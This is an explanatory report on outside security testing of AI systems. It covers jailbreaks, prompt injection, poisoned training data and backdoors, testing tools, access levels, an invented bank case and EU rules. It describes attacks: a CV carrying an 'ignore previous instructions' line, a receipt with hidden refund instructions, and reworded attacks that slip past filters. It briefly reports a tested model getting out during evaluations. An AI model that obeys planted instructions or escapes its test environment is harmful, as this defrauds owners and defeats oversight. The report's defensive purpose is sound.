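# Security and resilience testing of AI systems by outside technology partners

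## What is tested, who tests it, and the words used

Companies that build or run AI systems often let outsiders attack those systems, so that the companies learn of weaknesses before criminals exploit them. These outsiders are called testing partners, and they may be security consultancies, firms that specialise in AI, universities, government institutes or independent researchers. Each agreed piece of work is called an engagement. It has a scope, which is a written list of what the testers may attack, which methods they may use, and what they must leave alone.

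An AI system is an AI model together with the application, data, tools, accounts and computers through which people use it. The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer has adjusted in training until the model continues a piece of text in a useful way. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper written mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that attackers go after the weakest part of a system, whether that is the AI or the ordinary software around it. A tester who examines only one part therefore doesn't imitate a real attacker very well.

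### Four layers

A rough division of the system into four layers makes the rest easier to follow.

The typical weakness in a model itself is the jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do something its safeguards, including its training, should make it refuse, such as helping with a chemical weapon. Some models are much harder to jailbreak than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak.

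The next layer is the application and the tools it can use, such as a mailbox or a database. Its characteristic weakness is prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the text, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants it in a web page or document that the system will read later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The harm is limited to a wrong score if the tool can only print scores, but if it can also send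 email or open files, the attacker can in effect do those things too.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, and NIST classifies jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack. The main practical difference is that the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in an indirect prompt injection.

The supply chain lies below the application and consists of the data and software that the owner took from somebody else. A public training dataset may be just a list of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and put poisoned documents there. These documents can plant a backdoor, such as a phrase that works as a jailbreak whenever somebody types it. Software packages and ready-made models carry a similar risk. In the IBM article *How red teaming helps safeguard the infrastructure behind AI models*, Owen-Jackson reports that researchers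 found around a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository. In one case, hackers posed as the genetic testing company 23andMe, and users downloaded a password-stealing model thousands of times before anyone removed it.

The last part tested is the infrastructure, meaning the servers and cloud accounts that hold the weights, the access keys and the logs of what users typed. It has long-familiar weaknesses, such as a misconfigured server that lets too many people in, a default password or a missing update. The newer risk is that an attacker can use them to steal the model. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that someone who does so can use the model for any purpose and get around the developer's controls.

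Some of the worst problems belong to no single layer. Owen-Jackson describes an assistant that summarises meeting recordings. It needs to read the recordings, but its plug-in can also read everything else in the user's storage account, and perhaps write to it. Every component may be working as its maker intended, yet one successful prompt injection could reach confidential files. Sinha and colleagues add that, conversely, engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they put the right controls around them.

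### Why a language model is an unusual target

An ordinary program given the same input twice will normally do the same thing both times. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and applications usually let it choose with some randomness among the likely candidates. The same attack can therefore fail several times and then work. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the specialist testing firm Irregular gave OpenAI's model ten long hacking scenarios. The model succeeded at least once on nine of them, but its average success rate was 59%. The model was the attacker in these tests, but a model under attack varies in the same way, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work.

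Instructions and data also reach the model through the same channel. Databases had a related problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a command into a web form and the database ran it. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database never runs data as a command. David C argues that language models offer no such fix, because inside the model there is no distinction between instructions and data, only a next token to predict. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling outside text as data or by training the model to prioritise its real instructions. Blocking known phrases is a poor defence because attackers can always reword them. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix this problem the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

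That changes what a repair means. A flaw in ordinary software often comes down to a few lines of code, and once a programmer has corrected them a second test, or retest, can confirm that the hole has gone. With a model, the developer trains it further or adds a filter, and the failure becomes rarer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and it still leaves about one request in twelve that the model did not refuse. (GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models that held in FAR.AI's test. The results need not conflict, because OpenAI's percentages seem to describe the model's own refusals, and the company runs further safeguards, including monitoring, around the model.)

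The difference from ordinary software is one of degree. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers consider impossible to patch in general. The industry blocks the specific attacks it knows about and makes the rest harder to carry out. Much of AI security works the same way, but a larger share of the known weaknesses can't be fixed.

### Kinds of test

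Several sorts of test go by overlapping names, and they answer different questions.

| Test | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software automatically checks machines and applications for common faults | Does the system have weaknesses that are already well known? |
| Penetration test | Authorised testers try to find and exploit weaknesses, within a scope and a time limit | Can a skilled attacker get in through these parts, and how far? |
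| Red teaming | Testers play an adversary who has a particular goal | Could such an adversary reach the goal? |
| Bug bounty | The owner makes a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports under published rules | What do many people find when they look in their own time? |
| Public competition | A crowd attacks chosen targets during an event | Which attacks occur to a large and varied group? |
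| Capability evaluation | Testers set a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network | What can the model do? |
| Resilience testing | Testers attack, overload or disable parts of the system | Does it keep working, detect the trouble and recover? |

A scan is the cheapest of these. NCSC's *Vulnerability scanning tools and services* recommends scanning infrastructure at least once a month, but says automated scanning cannot match a penetration test in breadth or depth. An infrastructure scanner works largely by identifying which version of a program is running and looking it up in a library of known faults. This suits servers, but a jailbreak has no version number to look up. Separate automated tools test models by sending them large numbers of hostile prompts.

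NIST's *penetration testing* collects official definitions of the term, most of which describe assessors trying to defeat a system's security features. In several, the assessors work "under specific constraints", so how much a clean result shows depends on what those constraints were. According to another definition, most penetration tests involve looking for combinations of weaknesses, because two small faults together may give more access than either does alone.

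Every test requires deciding which attacker to imitate. Testers usually do this with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. For example, a teenager who can only use the chat window calls for different tests than a dishonest employee with a password.

### Two meanings of red teaming

"Red teaming" causes more confusion than any other term in the field. In security, NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attack, under realistic conditions, on an organisation's missions or business processes. It assesses the organisation as well as its computers. NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* more loosely, as an organised search for flaws in an AI system, which testers often carry out under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. This definition doesn't require an adversary, so someone who gets a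 chatbot to produce hate speech has found a flaw and counts as a red-teamer without breaking into anything.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. American Cold War simulations used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems. AI developers then borrowed the term from cybersecurity. Many people first heard it in August 2023 at the hacker conference DEF CON, where the White House co-hosted a competition and thousands signed up to test eight language models. According to CSET, most of the challenges involved getting a model to behave badly, such as by confidently stating a wrong answer to a sum or giving away a fake credit card number. *Red Teaming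 LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) credits a US executive order and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic with making red teaming a standard part of AI evaluation.

CSET objects that this kind of prompting is more like stress-testing software than carrying out a cyberattack, and that it overlooks threats such as theft of the model. Automation has broadened the term "red teaming" further. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated methods now blur the line between red teaming and running a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions.

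The two communities have also diverged in practice. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All of the AI papers, but none of the cyber papers, recorded a team exploiting an AI component. None of the AI papers reported scanning or the planning that comes before an engagement. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what commercial testers do, but such a complete difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

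Researchers disagree on the remedy. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of cybersecurity red teaming. They describe and reject others' view that AI is different enough to need its own bug bounties and centres for reporting flaws. Majumdar and colleagues think both communities have narrowed the idea, since a red team's original job was to question a plan before anyone built it. Until this is settled, readers can learn very little from a company's statement that it has "red-teamed" its product, because the testers may have tried to steal customer records or to make a chatbot swear.

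### Who does the testing

Security consultancies have long experience of breaking into real organisations. SpecterOps, for example, attacks client networks and reuses what worked when it builds practice networks. In Britain, some consultancies also have official approval. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* describes a scheme under which companies that NCSC has assured may test public-sector systems and critical infrastructure. Security consultancies are strongest in infrastructure and applications, and not all of them know much about AI models.

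Some outside testers are firms that specialize in AI. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* says that the company runs controlled simulations on the most advanced models, and that OpenAI has cited its evaluations in the documents published with several of these models. Such a firm may have access to a model before its public release.

Crowdsourced platforms run bug bounties and similar programmes on an owner's behalf. They offer variety, because hundreds of people with different habits will try things that a team of four would not think of. Public exercises rely on the same variety. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for more of them because red teaming aims to cover a system's whole "harm surface". It also concedes that few people have tried to run large public programmes.

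Universities contribute methods for both attack and defence. David C names work by researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH as one of the first major publications on designing applications to reduce the harm from prompt injection.

Government institutes have specialists in dangerous subjects and a public reason to test AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its experts look for weaknesses in the safeguards of leading models, both to help the developers and to inform governments. The developers take part voluntarily. OpenAI says the institute has been testing the company's protections against biological misuse since May 2025, and that this work is not tied to any one product launch.

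### The model as target and the model as attacker

In most of these tests, the AI system is the target, but in a cybersecurity capability evaluation, the model attacks something else. In Irregular's assessment, for example, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in widely used products.

A more recent example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the AI Security Institute spent five months on it with SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 in model usage. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, so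 the result shows what the model could do for someone who had already got past them. Measuring how hard they are to get past requires a separate test, like FAR.AI's. The two tests are related, because a jailbreak is more useful to an attacker when the model can do more.

Capability evaluations and resilience tests are easy to confuse, partly because the same organizations do both. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises practice networks for evaluating models alongside the firm's ordinary attack services. Irregular says it tests models for both misuse in cyber operations and resilience to attack, as does the AI Security Institute. Capability evaluations also carry a risk, since a model that can attack a practice network can attack a real one if it gets out. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes this happening during tests with Irregular.

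## How an outside security test of an AI system is agreed and carried out

The bank and figures in this example are invented, but the test follows the usual steps. The bank's website has an AI support assistant that can issue refunds and read receipts and letters that customers upload. The bank rents the model from an AI developer and has built everything else itself. It hires an outside firm to attack the assistant for ten working days.

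*AI security testing*, from the OWASP AI Exchange, lists the steps in a security test. OWASP is a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. The owner and the testers agree on objectives and a scope, study the system and work out who might attack it. The testers then devise attacks, carry them out and rate what they find. The owner fixes the problems, and the testers check the fixes. Decisions made in the first few days limit what even skilled testers can find.

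### Threat model and scope

The threat model determines which tests are allowed and what counts as a failure. CSET explains threat models with the example of a bank testing its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it may give its red team lockpicks and rope. If it fears that someone will persuade an employee to open the vault, it may give the team personnel files instead, because lockpicks would only make that person look suspicious.

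Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, suggest starting each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" At OpenAI, internal teams usually draw up the initial list of areas, because they have seen the early results and know how the model was developed. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. This is practical, but it means the people who built the system also choose where the outsiders start looking.

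Our bank picks two kinds of attacker to test against: a customer who wants a refund they aren't owed, and a criminal who sends customers a doctored letter, hoping that one of them will upload it and the assistant will then reveal account details. The bank leaves out dishonest employees, so nobody in this engagement will look for instructions that an employee could hide in the help articles the assistant searches.

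The scope turns these choices into a list.

| Part of the system | In or out | Reason or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window and document upload | In | Both attackers would use them |
| Refund tool, in a test copy | In | Testers can issue refunds in pretend money |
| The assistant's code, settings and standing instructions | In, to read only | Saves the testers days of guessing |
| Help articles the assistant searches | Out | Only employees can edit them |
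| The developer's servers and model weights | Out | They don't belong to the bank |
| Real customers' accounts | Out | Privacy |
| Tricking bank staff | Out | The bank tests this separately |
| Overloading the service | Out | Other teams share the test computers |

Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they prevent testers from trying some attacks that cross several parts of the system. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends agreeing in advance which layers the test must cover and how deeply, and then reporting every untested category as a finding.

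Time is another limit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of leading models have had from less than a week to more than 20 working days before release. Apollo, an outside evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those were capability evaluations, but a short deadline has much the same effect on a security test. Testers rely on attacks they already have, with little time to build new ones or repeat those that nearly worked. The bank's ten days leave seven for testing, after the firm sets aside one for setup and two for writing the report.

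### Choosing the firm

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is a guide to help buyers tell serious testing from a packaged set of jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises the guide's warning signs, which include passing off a stock jailbreak library as original work, promising complete coverage, and testing what the model writes but not what it does with its tools. Better vendors design tests for the particular system, find previously unknown problems, and have a person check every serious finding.

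The point about tools matters most to the bank, because a firm could send ten thousand hostile prompts through the chat window and write a long report without ever uploading a document. The guide also advises buyers to distrust a severity score if the vendor can't explain how to calculate or reproduce it. Buyers can check this before signing by asking for a sample report.

### Permission and confidentiality

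Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so the testers need written permission. The bank can give it only for systems the bank controls. If the testers want to attack the developer's model service or the cloud company's machines, those companies have to agree as well.

Charnock and colleagues list the usual legal safeguards: a non-disclosure agreement, an engagement letter and rules of engagement. They also borrow practical safeguards from other industries, such as using accounts that expire automatically and giving each person only the information they need for their job. The rules of engagement typically specify when testing may take place, whom to phone if something breaks, and when to stop. These rules also affect the results, since testers who must stop as soon as they get in, for example, won't learn how far an intruder could go.

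Confidentiality has to protect the bank, its customers and the developer. To keep its customers' data from leaking, the bank should find out how long the testing firm keeps data and who else receives it. The recipients may include another AI company if the testers use that company's model, according to Help Net Security. Charnock and colleagues describe a different risk for the developer, which is that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

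Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can help people misuse the model, so testers have reason to keep such findings private. But a very strict confidentiality agreement could stop the bank's testers from telling the developer about a weakness in the model, leaving every other company that rents it exposed. A short clause allowing the testing firm to report such weaknesses to the developer would solve this.

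### What each level of access lets testers find

Access varies more than any other part of an engagement. A tester may have the source code but not the weights, or the reverse, so the levels below can't be strictly ranked.

| What the testers have | What it helps them find | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Attacks that any customer could carry out against the real safeguards | Rare failures, because limits on use keep the number of attempts low |
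| A programming interface (API), through which software sends requests directly | Failures that show up only over many attempts or under certain settings | Faults in the website and tools around the model |
| Source code and configuration | Missing checks, and tools with too many permissions | Weaknesses inside the model |
| A model with its safeguards off | What an attacker could do after getting past them | How hard it is to get past them |
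| Weights and internal documents | Attacks worked out from the model's internals, and gaps in the company's own tests | Whether an outsider could manage the same attack |

People in the field often describe access by colour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as sending inputs and seeing outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access includes the weights. Access to source code, training data and internal test results is a separate class, called "outside-the-box" access.

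The terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" are not used consistently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the access of a company that runs somebody else's model and holds the logs, prompts, document stores and records of tool use, but not the weights. The bank could offer its testers all of that, but it may not be able to offer grey-box access in the other sense, because the developer decides whether to reveal the model's reasoning and probabilities. A contract should therefore list exactly what the testers will receive.

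Deeper access mainly helps testers catch problems they would otherwise miss. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of starting a forbidden answer. A tester who sees only outputs could easily try twenty times and see nothing, but one who can see the model's output probabilities may notice the problem on the first attempt. A tester with access to the weights can also calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output.

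Testing with a model's weights can be useful even if real attackers don't have them, because secrecy is a weak defence. The OWASP AI Exchange partly accepts the objection that such tests are unrealistic, and lets testers skip them when theft of the model is very unlikely. But it also gives an example in which keeping the weights secret doesn't protect the system. The system estimates a horse's age from a photograph, and testers without its weights fail to fool it in any harmful way. They then train a substitute model on a collection of horse pictures, use it to create misleading images, and try those on the real system. Some of the images work, and one would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails the test.

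Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model's output probabilities can reveal its size and design, and that a dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. They think technical and legal controls can probably manage these risks. They suggest black-box access for a minor update and white-box access when a release depends on the result. In practice, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers decide what access outsiders get, and it is often only an API.

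The bank risks less by showing testers its own code. Testers have only seven days, a limit a criminal doesn't face, and reading the settings makes up for some of that difference. Some owners prefer to tell testers nothing, arguing that a criminal would also start with nothing.

### The copy and the live product

The testers work on a copy of the assistant, with invented customers and fake money, because an attack on the live one could trigger real refunds or expose real letters. The drawback is that a copy is never quite the same as the live system. Help Net Security says serious vendors should support safe sandboxing, meaning an isolated place to try destructive tool calls.

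Ahmad and colleagues describe the tradeoffs of testing a model at different stages of development. An early version without safeguards can show the model's emerging abilities, but it is harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. A later version with safeguards is closer to the product but may still lack the systems that detect and respond to abuse. Only the released product has all the safeguards and systems, and by then the public is using it too.

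The bank's copy differs from the live assistant in more ordinary ways. The fraud team doesn't monitor the copy, and it holds fifty tidy documents instead of millions of messy ones. An engineer may have switched off a filter that kept interrupting the tests, or the developer may have updated the live model since the bank made the copy. Some of these differences make the copy easier to attack than the live assistant, and others make it harder.

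The OWASP AI Exchange therefore tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the live system. Attacks should also take the same route as real input. If a tester pastes a hostile document straight into the model's prompt, the test skips the upload filter and the program that extracts the text, either of which might have stopped the attack. The bank and its testers agree to write down every known difference from the live system and to repeat the most serious attack once on the live assistant, using the firm's own account and a one-pound refund.

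### Working by hand and with automated tools

Human experts are good at noticing things that nobody thought to look for. Ahmad and colleagues report that outside testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Testers of the image generator DALL-E found they could get around its ban on sexual images by describing things that look similar. Both findings depended on somebody noticing an odd result and following it up.

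Human testers can also hold a long conversation and change course as it goes. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, a safeguard that holds on the first message may fail by the tenth, so success against single prompts is weak evidence that it will hold in longer exchanges. But skilled testers are expensive and can try only so many things in seven days, and Ahmad and colleagues add that reading harmful material all day can hurt them psychologically. As models improve, judging whether an answer is dangerous also takes more expertise.

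Automated tools are much faster. CSET surveyed 23 resources for AI red teaming, 18 of which could run tests directly against a model. NVIDIA's garak, one of the best known, sends a model a fixed set of prompts centred on prompt injection. Such tools are convenient and can report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. But they test only for the attacks in their collection, and somebody has to keep adding new ones.

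PyRIT, short for Python Risk Identification Tool, can use one AI system to attack another, so it can adapt its messages to the answers it gets. The AI Security Institute's Inspect provides software for running tests, but testers have to supply their own prompts and code. That makes it more flexible, but a team without programmers would struggle to use it.

These tools also need a way to decide whether an attack worked. More than half of those in CSET's survey can use an AI model as the grader, and none had built-in support for human grading. CSET found no discussion of the AI graders' reliability in the tools' documentation. Simple rules can produce false positives. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of asking a chatbot for John's phone number and counting any series of digits as a leak. That rule is quick to run, but it would also count an order number. For an assistant that can use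 tools, it's usually better to check what happened afterwards, such as whether the refund service received a request.

A ready-made collection of attacks also isn't tailored to the bank. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to adapt their attacks to the system, for example by trying to get a car dealership's chatbot to quote a price. Testers can then vary each attack automatically, with synonyms or different formatting, to see whether it gets past a filter. If the filter blocks these variations, the bank can mainly conclude that it stops people who are playing around, since a determined attacker can use the same tools.

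A checklist helps testers avoid missing whole areas. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* reports that OWASP released version 1.0 of its guide in November 2025. The OWASP repository contains 32 named tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. They cover prompt injection and model theft, but also bias, toxic output and over-reliance on AI. A vendor who offers "OWASP testing" should therefore say which of the 32 tests that includes.

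Manual and automated approaches work best together. Ahmad and colleagues describe how human testers of DALL-E 3 first found problems, such as images that could spread misinformation. OpenAI then used GPT-4 to write many more prompts like the testers' and to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote them. The company could repeat this with little effort, but the test covered only the kinds of problem that the human testers had found.

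### Frontier models as testers

In the newest approach, a leading AI model does much of the attacking. It can read the code, form a theory about a weakness, test it and change its approach. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's researchers also used its specialised security models to find two unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. GPT-6.2 Astra has now broken into the Zero Energy practice network on every run, which makes it hard to maintain the view in CSET's survey that AI lacks the creativity good red teaming needs.

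AI developers restrict model abilities that would help criminals, but these restrictions also hinder legitimate security testers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models were refusing requests from many defenders. OpenAI responded with Daybreak, a programme that places fewer restrictions on approved defenders and has had two tiers since August 2026.

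Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders. It offers general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for work such as finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code and checking that a patch works. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* explains that Blue removes the cyber safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the model itself can still refuse some requests that would be equally useful to an attacker.

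Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for security. OpenAI permits their use for authorised vulnerability research, security testing and exploit validation (confirming that an attacker could use a flaw). It launched with GPT-5.6-Cyber. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a newer model, which the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Only a small number of approved customers can use it at first, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

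Testing firms can join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, also known as the Daybreak Defense Network. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists consultancies such as Accenture, NCC Group and SpecterOps among the partners, and technology companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare. Partners may use OpenAI's cyber models for penetration testing, red teaming, finding and confirming vulnerabilities, responding to incidents and making repairs. Their customers don't get direct access to the models.

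OpenAI offers two kinds of partnership. A partner can build approved capabilities into a security product, or have its trained staff operate the model and give the customer the results. Firms apply through a form, but access isn't guaranteed. OpenAI says the safeguards "can include" identity checks, a defined scope, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work, so a customer has reason to ask which apply to its own engagement.

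The partners mainly use OpenAI's models to protect their customers, whose systems may or may not contain any AI, rather than to test the models themselves. Some of this work involves AI systems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* lists AI and agent security among the network's services, and quotes an executive at the security company Zscaler who says OpenAI's technology powers continuous AI red teaming there. SecurityBrief Asia reports OpenAI's figure of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces across Daybreak as a whole.

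TrustedSec, an American testing firm that joined the programme in October 2026, plans to use Blue for defensive analysis and Red for approved adversarial testing, and only with the client's authorisation. It also plans to have its consultants check the model's findings against the client's actual systems, because a flaw matters less if no attacker can reach it. What OpenAI and its partners have published about the programme is largely promotional, and it doesn't show how much more such a firm will find than it did before.

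The bank's testers use all three approaches. An automated tool runs overnight, a Daybreak model reads the code of the refund service, and two people spend their days testing the document upload, which looks like the most promising way in.

### One finding, from discovery to retest

On the fourth day, one of the testers uploads a fake receipt with an instruction for the assistant to issue a refund, hidden so that a person looking at the page wouldn't notice it. The assistant thanks the customer and pays out £200 in pretend money.

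So far the testers have seen the attack work only once. They first check the logs and confirm that the hidden line reached the model through the normal upload route. They then repeat the attack in twenty new conversations, and it works in seven. A single try would probably have failed, which is why the OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report a success rate.

In the next and most informative check, the testers bypass the model and ask the refund service directly to refund a payment that the customer never made, and the service issues the refund. The only safeguard was a line in the assistant's standing instructions telling it to refund genuine payments only. As the OWASP AI Exchange points out, a prompt injection can override a control that exists only in those instructions. Testers who looked only at the assistant's answers would have found that it could be tricked, but not that the refund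 service fails to check whether the payment was made.

The testers then rate the severity of the finding as high. For systems that can act, the OWASP AI Exchange suggests considering how much the system does on its own, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other AI agents, and whether anyone can undo the harm. The refund attack doesn't last or spread, but the assistant pays without anyone's approval, and a thief can withdraw the money before the bank notices. Any customer can upload a document, and testers should assume that attackers know the technique. Even at a success rate of seven in twenty, somebody who uploads ten receipts can expect three or four refunds, each up to the assistant's limit of £500.

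The bank's fraud manager disagrees and says her team would spot the pattern after two or three refunds. Her objection is fair, because quick detection reduces the harm, but the test copy had no fraud monitoring, so the testers have no evidence either way. They keep the rating and record her objection next to it. The next morning, the one-pound refund on the live assistant goes through without raising an alert, although such a small payment might not raise one anyway.

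The testers told the bank about the problem on the day they found it, and they deliver the written report on day ten. Ahmad and colleagues ask red teamers to record the prompt, the response, the type of problem, the level of risk and the reasons for that rating. The testers also include the software versions, the success rate and the result of the direct request to the refund service, and they state that nobody tested the help articles. If they had written only "prompt injection, high", the bank might have added a stricter instruction to the assistant and assumed the problem was fixed.

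SC Media reports that OWASP advises labelling outside text as untrusted and asking the user for confirmation before the model does anything irreversible. Confirmation would protect an innocent customer who had uploaded a criminal's letter, but it doesn't help here because the user is the thief and would confirm the refund. The bank therefore changes the refund service to check that the payment exists, belongs to this customer and hasn't already been refunded. A member of staff must approve any refund over £50. The bank also labels the text of uploaded documents as untrusted, but doesn't rely on the label.

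Three weeks later, one of the testers returns for two days to check the repair. The bank had paid for this visit in the original contract; otherwise only its own engineers would have checked the work. The original receipt now fails in all twenty attempts. When the tester rewrites the hidden line, the assistant still sends a refund request in two of twenty attempts, but the refund service rejects both. The model is still vulnerable to prompt injection, though this injection no longer costs the bank money.

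The tester also submits fifty honest refund claims, because a service that refused every claim would pass the first part of the retest. The service wrongly sends three of them to staff for approval, and the bank corrects the rule. The retest covers nothing else, so it can't show whether the repair has created a new vulnerability elsewhere in the payment system.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings may no longer describe a system after it changes. The bank therefore adds the receipt, its variations and the honest claims to its automatic tests, and reruns them whenever the developer updates the model.

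## What standards, laws and company disclosures say is covered

The bank in the example chose to hire outside testers, which AI law probably would not have required. Separate financial rules do require some large banks to test their live systems with realistic simulated attacks. Most rules on AI security require a system to withstand attacks, or require its developer to test it, but allow the developer's own staff to do the testing.

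Some codes and company policies commit companies to outside testing. People can hold a company to that commitment, but showing that anyone carried out a good test requires a record of what the testers attacked, what access and time they had, and what they found.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. *Article 15*, the main security rule for systems, applies only to those classed as "high-risk". These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as deciding who gets a loan, and AI in some regulated products. The bank's refund assistant probably falls outside both groups.

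Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be resilient against outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against attacks including poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attempts to extract confidential information. The article doesn't mention outside testers or set a minimum number or strength of attacks that a system must survive.

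It also does not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the dates through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). It did so partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for writing the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, so developers still have no standard under the Act for testing a high-risk system's security.

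The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, has required developers of models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones) to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Commission could start enforcing this a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But here too the developer can use its own staff. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to "internal or independent external testing".

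A voluntary code of practice for these models, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025 according to CSET, contains a firmer commitment to outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk and must give them adequate access. This access could include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

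A company can skip the outside assessment if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception may matter in practice, because *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier models. Charnock and colleagues add that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, so a company and its evaluators could easily disagree about what access the company must provide.

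The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". In the bank's case, the code might lead to outside tests of the rented model, but not of the refund service, which had the expensive flaw.

Many developers have signed, though Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not when *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026. That paper says companies that sign and comply are legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements. According to the European Parliament's more recent timeline, however, only official European standards can create such a presumption, and the Commission hasn't yet requested any for general-purpose models.

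The UK's voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security recommends that developers and operators use independent security testers with relevant skills. The European standards body ETSI has based a standard on the code. An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors can do much of their work by reading documents and interviewing staff, so an audit may not include security testing.

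### What developers promise

Many leading developers publish safety frameworks, policies for finding and managing the most serious risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, it gives a score, quotations from the framework and the reasons for the score.

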